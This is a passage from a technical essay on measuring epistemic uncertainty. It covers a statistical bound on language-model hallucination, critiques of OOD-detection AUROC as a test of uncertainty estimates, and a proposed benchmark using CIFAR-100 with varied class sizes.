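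Kalai and colleagues link such errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 randomly drawn statements about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whom no other statement mentions. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of concerning someone the other 999 don't mention, so the next statement from the same source should concern a new person about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. A model that has learned the distribution of the text must also put about 20% of its probability on statements about new people, and almost all of these will be false because the model can only guess the dates.

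The general result compares generating statements with judging them. Suppose one uses the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The test is an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. If $|V|$ is the number of true statements and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ the share of test statements misjudged, then the share of generated statements that are false satisfies

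$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

In the birthday example, a model that rejects every statement about new people misjudges 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the mixture. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so the error rate is at least $20\%-0.3\%-\delta$.

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true probability in the source. A model that only repeats its training text makes no errors. It puts 100% of its probability on statements that make up only 80% of the source, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the lower bound disappears.

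The birthday argument assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, that the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern from which to infer them, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to lead the model to make more mistakes. The bound applies to a model after its initial training on text. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving such answers no more credit than wrong ones.

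The bound uses the facts seen once in training to estimate how much probability belongs to facts that never appear there. It doesn't imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. Birthdays have no label noise, so one mention is in principle enough to learn one. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), concludes that there is no statistical reason for initial training to cause errors about facts that appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic.

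*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests language models on concepts that don't exist, cites several studies in which models invented more information about concepts that were rarer in their training data. It also finds that models behave very similarly on rare and nonexistent concepts. This evidence concerns what models write, so it doesn't show whether their confidence reflects how often a fact appeared in training, since a model can invent an answer while giving it a low probability.

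Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the confidence of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, when it classified film reviews, questions and news articles. The model was less accurate and less well calibrated on atypical prompts. They measured atypicality by the probability the model gave the prompt, which is an estimate of density rather than a count of examples. Johnson and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data in their experiment with the digits of π, but they used a small model trained for the purpose. To test a large model directly, researchers could count the mentions of each fact in its training text and compare the counts with the model's confidence, separately for right and wrong answers.

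## Whether detection benchmarks can test epistemic uncertainty

Ordinary datasets contain the correct label for each input but no correct value for a model's epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers therefore have to judge uncertainty estimates indirectly, by how much they help with some other task, often OOD detection.

In their 2025 comparison, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and computed three versions of epistemic uncertainty, each based on a different loss. With ensembles and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the AUROCs were 0.860 for log loss, 0.852 for Brier loss and 0.762 for zero-one loss. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, describe OOD detection as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. They found that evidential methods had some of the lowest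 AUROCs on ImageNet, and count this as further evidence that these methods don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, also treat strong detection as a sign of a good representation of epistemic uncertainty.

According to the 2025 comparison, AUROC depends on both the quality of a measure and the kind of shift in the test, so mutual information may not perform best on every test. The *probly* benchmark also includes other tasks, and the field will probably need more, according to its paper.

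The reasoning behind the test has four steps:

1. A model is ignorant about OOD inputs.
2. It is knowledgeable about in-distribution inputs.
3. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore scores OOD inputs higher.
4. AUROC is the probability of that ordering, so a higher AUROC means a better measure.

### Are models ignorant about all foreign inputs?

A classifier can't correctly label an image from a class it wasn't trained on, but it may still be right under covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide at which step the images become OOD.

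Epistemic uncertainty can also be low outside the support of the training data. In the three-region example, no training input has features $(0.5, 0, 0)$. But Bayesian linear regression gives an input with these features a variance of $0.25/1001=0.00025$, a quarter of the variance at A, because the 1,000 labels at A determine the only weight that affects its prediction. This low variance is correct if the linear model is correct. If all the foreign inputs in a benchmark were of this kind, the correct variance would have an AUROC of 0.

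Even when a benchmark tests only new classes, the result depends on which new classes it contains. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) interprets distance from the training data as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the predicted classes as aleatoric uncertainty. In its two-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis distance detected only an out-of-distribution cluster far from the training data, while the softmax score detected out-of-distribution points near the boundary between the two training classes.

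The same thing happened with images. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.882 for the softmax score. But when the out-of-distribution images showed seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble CIFAR-10's ships, automobiles and birds, the softmax score did better, with an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.804 for the Mahalanobis distance. If Kaur and colleagues' interpretation is right, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty outperformed a measure of epistemic uncertainty on the second test.

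### Are models knowledgeable about all familiar inputs?

Region B and the rare classes of long-tailed datasets are exceptions. The test still rewards a low score for every familiar input, including those the model gets wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detector thresholds, notes that a classifier often misclassifies some examples even in its training data.

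The ordering in the third step can therefore be wrong for particular pairs. Suppose a network was trained on thousands of pictures of dogs and four pictures of a rare bird. Its epistemic uncertainty should probably be lower for a new breed of dog than for another picture of the bird. But if the benchmark counts new breeds as OOD, as Valdenegro-Toro does, a measure that ranks the two this way will score worse for it.

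### What a perfect AUROC leaves open

Now suppose C is the only foreign region, so the model is ignorant about every foreign input, and familiar inputs come almost entirely from A. Even under these good conditions, the test can't distinguish between scores that disagree completely about B.

| Score | Region A | Region B | Region C | AUROC, C against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0145 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.000 |
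| Seen or unseen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Entropy of the maximum-likelihood classifier | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Density | 0.004 | 5.5 | infinite | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=5$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.998 |

The posterior standard deviation is a sensible measure of epistemic uncertainty. The second score only records whether a region has any training data. B appears more familiar than A by entropy. All three scores get a perfect AUROC.

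The nearest-neighbour score is the same for B and C, but these ties lower its AUROC by only 0.002 because B supplies just 0.4% of the familiar inputs. In Hofman and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the AUROC of mutual information from ensembles had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.005 across three runs, so a difference of 0.002 would be hard to notice. FPR95 is 0% for all five scores.

Developers can also raise the AUROC by training for it. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which improved detection of new classes on most of their test sets, partly by making the network worse at classification. Accuracy fell on familiar images, and by more than 10% on images with covariate shift.

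Defenders of the test can reply that passing it is a minimum requirement. If a cat–dog classifier's epistemic score is low for pictures of house numbers, something is wrong with the score or with the features it is computed from, and researchers can discover this without knowing the true probabilities. This is a good reason to run the test and to reject a measure that fails it badly, but not to rank two measures with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86.

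### The argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues object on more basic grounds that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong signal for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. As a model is trained on more and more in-distribution data, they argue, the posterior over its parameters shrinks towards a single point and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist.

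To illustrate this, they trained a linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of a network trained on ImageNet. They then applied a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the layer's weights with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, and averaged predictions over the plausible weights. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and detection performance fell towards that of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights.

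Averaging explains this result. Suppose that for an out-of-distribution input, the log-odds of "truck" against "dog" have a mean of 4. If their standard deviation is 3, the averaged probability of "truck" is about 87%. As the standard deviation shrinks to zero, the probability rises to 98%, and the input looks more familiar even though the model has learned nothing about inputs like it.

The general argument, however, also assumes that certainty about the parameters brings certainty at inputs that the data never constrains. This assumption fails in the three-region example, where data from A and B never reduces the uncertainty at C. It also fails for Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Even if we know its exact path up to time 1, its position at time $1+d$ has a variance of $d$. In both cases, more data from familiar inputs makes detection easier, because it reduces uncertainty at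 those inputs and leaves it unchanged at foreign ones.

But the step is valid if the familiar data determines every parameter. Under some priors over functions, familiar data can also determine the whole function. If one assumes that a function is analytic, an extreme form of smoothness, its exact values on any interval determine it everywhere.

Li and colleagues' linear layer is probably close to such a case, because real features vary at least slightly in almost every direction. In Bayesian linear regression with prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior variance of the weight along a direction with average squared feature value $m$ is $1/(1+Nm)$ after $N$ examples. If $m=0.0001$, this variance is 0.91 after 1,000 examples but 0.01 after a million. The layer then extrapolates very confidently along that direction, even if the linear rule no longer holds there.

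Even then, vanishing uncertainty doesn't have to ruin detection. Let $M$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs. If $M$ is invertible, then for large $N$

$$x^\top(I+NM)^{-1}x\approx\frac1N\,x^\top M^{-1}x.$$

The variance shrinks everywhere, but the factor $1/N$ is the same for all inputs and doesn't affect their order. Since AUROC depends only on the order, it approaches the AUROC of $x^\top M^{-1}x$, which is closely related to the Mahalanobis score. Li and colleagues' experiment instead used the largest averaged class probability, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. It shows that averaging over the posterior helps less as the amount of data grows, but not that the variance becomes useless for ranking.

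These replies do not refute their point that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty concerns which known label applies, not whether the input is foreign. That point also counts against using detection to test epistemic uncertainty. In a model like their linear layer, more data can make the weight estimates more accurate while the benchmark result gets worse.

### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. They argue that a safety monitor should flag every input outside that scope, whether or not it is out of distribution. They regard OOD detection as an unnecessary proxy for this task, since anyone with labelled test data can check directly which predictions are wrong.

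Their brightness figures show how much detecting OOD images can differ from detecting errors. Suppose half of the test images are originals and half have the first level of brightening. A perfect OOD detector flags every brightened image and no originals. Only 19.6% of the flagged predictions are wrong. The detector also misses every error on the originals, where 6.3% of predictions are wrong, and these make up about a quarter of all errors. Its AUROC is 1.0 for detecting brightened images but only about 0.65 for detecting errors.

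Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors with two network designs on 27 foreign datasets, which included new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. They found that excellent OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OOD data did not identify the best one for catching errors. Detectors also improved when they learned only from training examples that the network classified correctly. This suggests a weakness in methods such as orthonormal certificates, which aim for a score of zero on every training example, including those the network misclassifies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes detecting OOD data from catching errors, in systems that use cameras to help land aircraft.

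In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) similarly observe that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but test only whether a method recognises foreign data. They recommend AURC (area under the risk–coverage curve), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

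AURC also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Some uncertainty methods change the classifier itself, so a measure that ignored accuracy could favor a method that adds many easily detected errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The classifier's maximum softmax probability performed best overall.

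Rankings changed similarly in the *probly* benchmark. On ImageNet, an ordinary single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where the model may decline to answer its most uncertain cases. But deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at flagging textures and photographs of plants and animals as out-of-distribution.

Error detection is a better test of a safety monitor, but it isn't a test of epistemic uncertainty either. Suppose all four labels in B were positive. Under the uniform prior, the prediction "positive" would then have a 17% chance of being wrong at B and a 30% chance at A. The epistemic standard deviation would be 0.14 at B and 0.0145 at A. A correct epistemic measure would therefore rank B as more uncertain, although errors would be almost twice as common at A. Hofman and colleagues (2025) prove that a model choosing when to decline to answer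 does best by declining first where expected loss is highest, and expected loss corresponds to total uncertainty. They therefore call it somewhat questionable to grade epistemic measures by how well they select which answers to withhold.

Active learning seems closer than OOD detection to the definition of epistemic uncertainty. It uses an uncertainty measure to select which inputs people should label next, so a good measure should select those the model would learn most from. But the results are mixed here too. In the 2025 comparison, the version of epistemic uncertainty based on zero-one loss selected better examples than the other two, which reverses the ranking from OOD detection.

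The *probly* benchmark also tested total uncertainty, which consistently beat epistemic uncertainty on tabular data and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, most uncertainty methods did no better than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10 mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched a single network trained on the inputs whose two most likely classes had the closest probabilities. An active-learning result therefore depends on the classifier and the selection rule as well as on the uncertainty measure.

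### Tests against known probabilities and growing data

One can also check uncertainty estimates against datasets with many human labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H. Hofman and colleagues do this in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* for methods that output a range of plausible probabilities for each class. They measure coverage, the share of inputs for which the true distribution lies within the predicted ranges. Ranges from 0 to 1 would always give full coverage, so they also measure efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of the ranges.

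Their own method starts with one trained classifier and shifts its logits as far as possible without making the training data too improbable. On CIFAR-10, it had a better combination of coverage and efficiency than three of the five competing methods, but all five had slightly higher AUROCs at OOD detection. Ranking by detection alone would therefore place the method below three others that described the true label distributions less well.

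Johnson and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual squared error on CIFAR-10H is a stricter test of the size of the uncertainty because it checks the amount at each level. But neither test varies the amount of training data between classes, and both usually average over all test inputs. A method whose ranges always missed the truth in region B would lose only 0.4 percentage points of coverage, so these tests have a similar problem to AUROC.

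Other tests vary the amount of data. Valdenegro-Toro says one should check that epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, and several studies in earlier sections retrained networks on smaller datasets to check this. The *probly* paper runs a more local version, in which a model learns from a stream of examples and the inputs suddenly move to a new region. Epistemic uncertainty rises sharply and then falls as examples from that region arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty stays high because the labels there are noisy. Region C thus becomes B and then A. The paper presents the experiment only as an illustration, but a benchmark could repeat it with many regions and record how quickly each method's epistemic uncertainty falls.

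### What a fair benchmark would contain

A few extra comparisons would be enough to tell the five scores in the earlier table apart:

| Test | Posterior standard deviation | Seen or unseen | Classifier entropy | Density | Nearest neighbours, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, B against A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC, C against B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B's score when all data grows 100-fold | falls | same | same | same | falls |
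| B's score when only A grows 100-fold | same | same | same | rises | same |

If A's labels carry no information about B, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave like the posterior standard deviation on all four tests. None of the other scores does so on all four. The density score doesn't reflect the amount of data, but it passes both ranking tests, so a benchmark that trains on a single dataset could never reveal this failure.

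CIFAR-100 would be convenient for a version with real images. Its 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as different kinds of fish or flower, and each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. A network could learn to predict only the group. Within each group, the five classes would get 0, 4, 40, 400 and 500 training images. Jaeger and colleagues already use part of this design by holding out one class from each group.

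Unlike ordinary OOD tests, this test can measure the network's error even where it has no training examples, because a fish of an unseen kind still has a correct label, "fish". Every level of training data would have 20 classes and 2,000 test images, so lucky guesses in a few classes would have little effect on the results. Reporting each level separately would also prevent an overall average from hiding the results for the sparse classes.

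The researchers would then train the network again with half as many images in every class, which halves the local counts but leaves the densities unchanged. In a third run, they would halve only the larger classes, so that the counts in the sparse classes stay the same while their densities rise. They would also shuffle some labels in selected classes to test whether label noise raises a score meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

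The benchmark should compare each score with the network's actual excess risk at each level, rather than with the number of images alone, because a network may learn about a rare kind of fish from the common ones. This requires several independent labels for at least some test images. The benchmark should also check the size of the scores, which AUROC can't measure because it depends only on their order. If the excess risk halves between two levels, an estimate of it should halve too.
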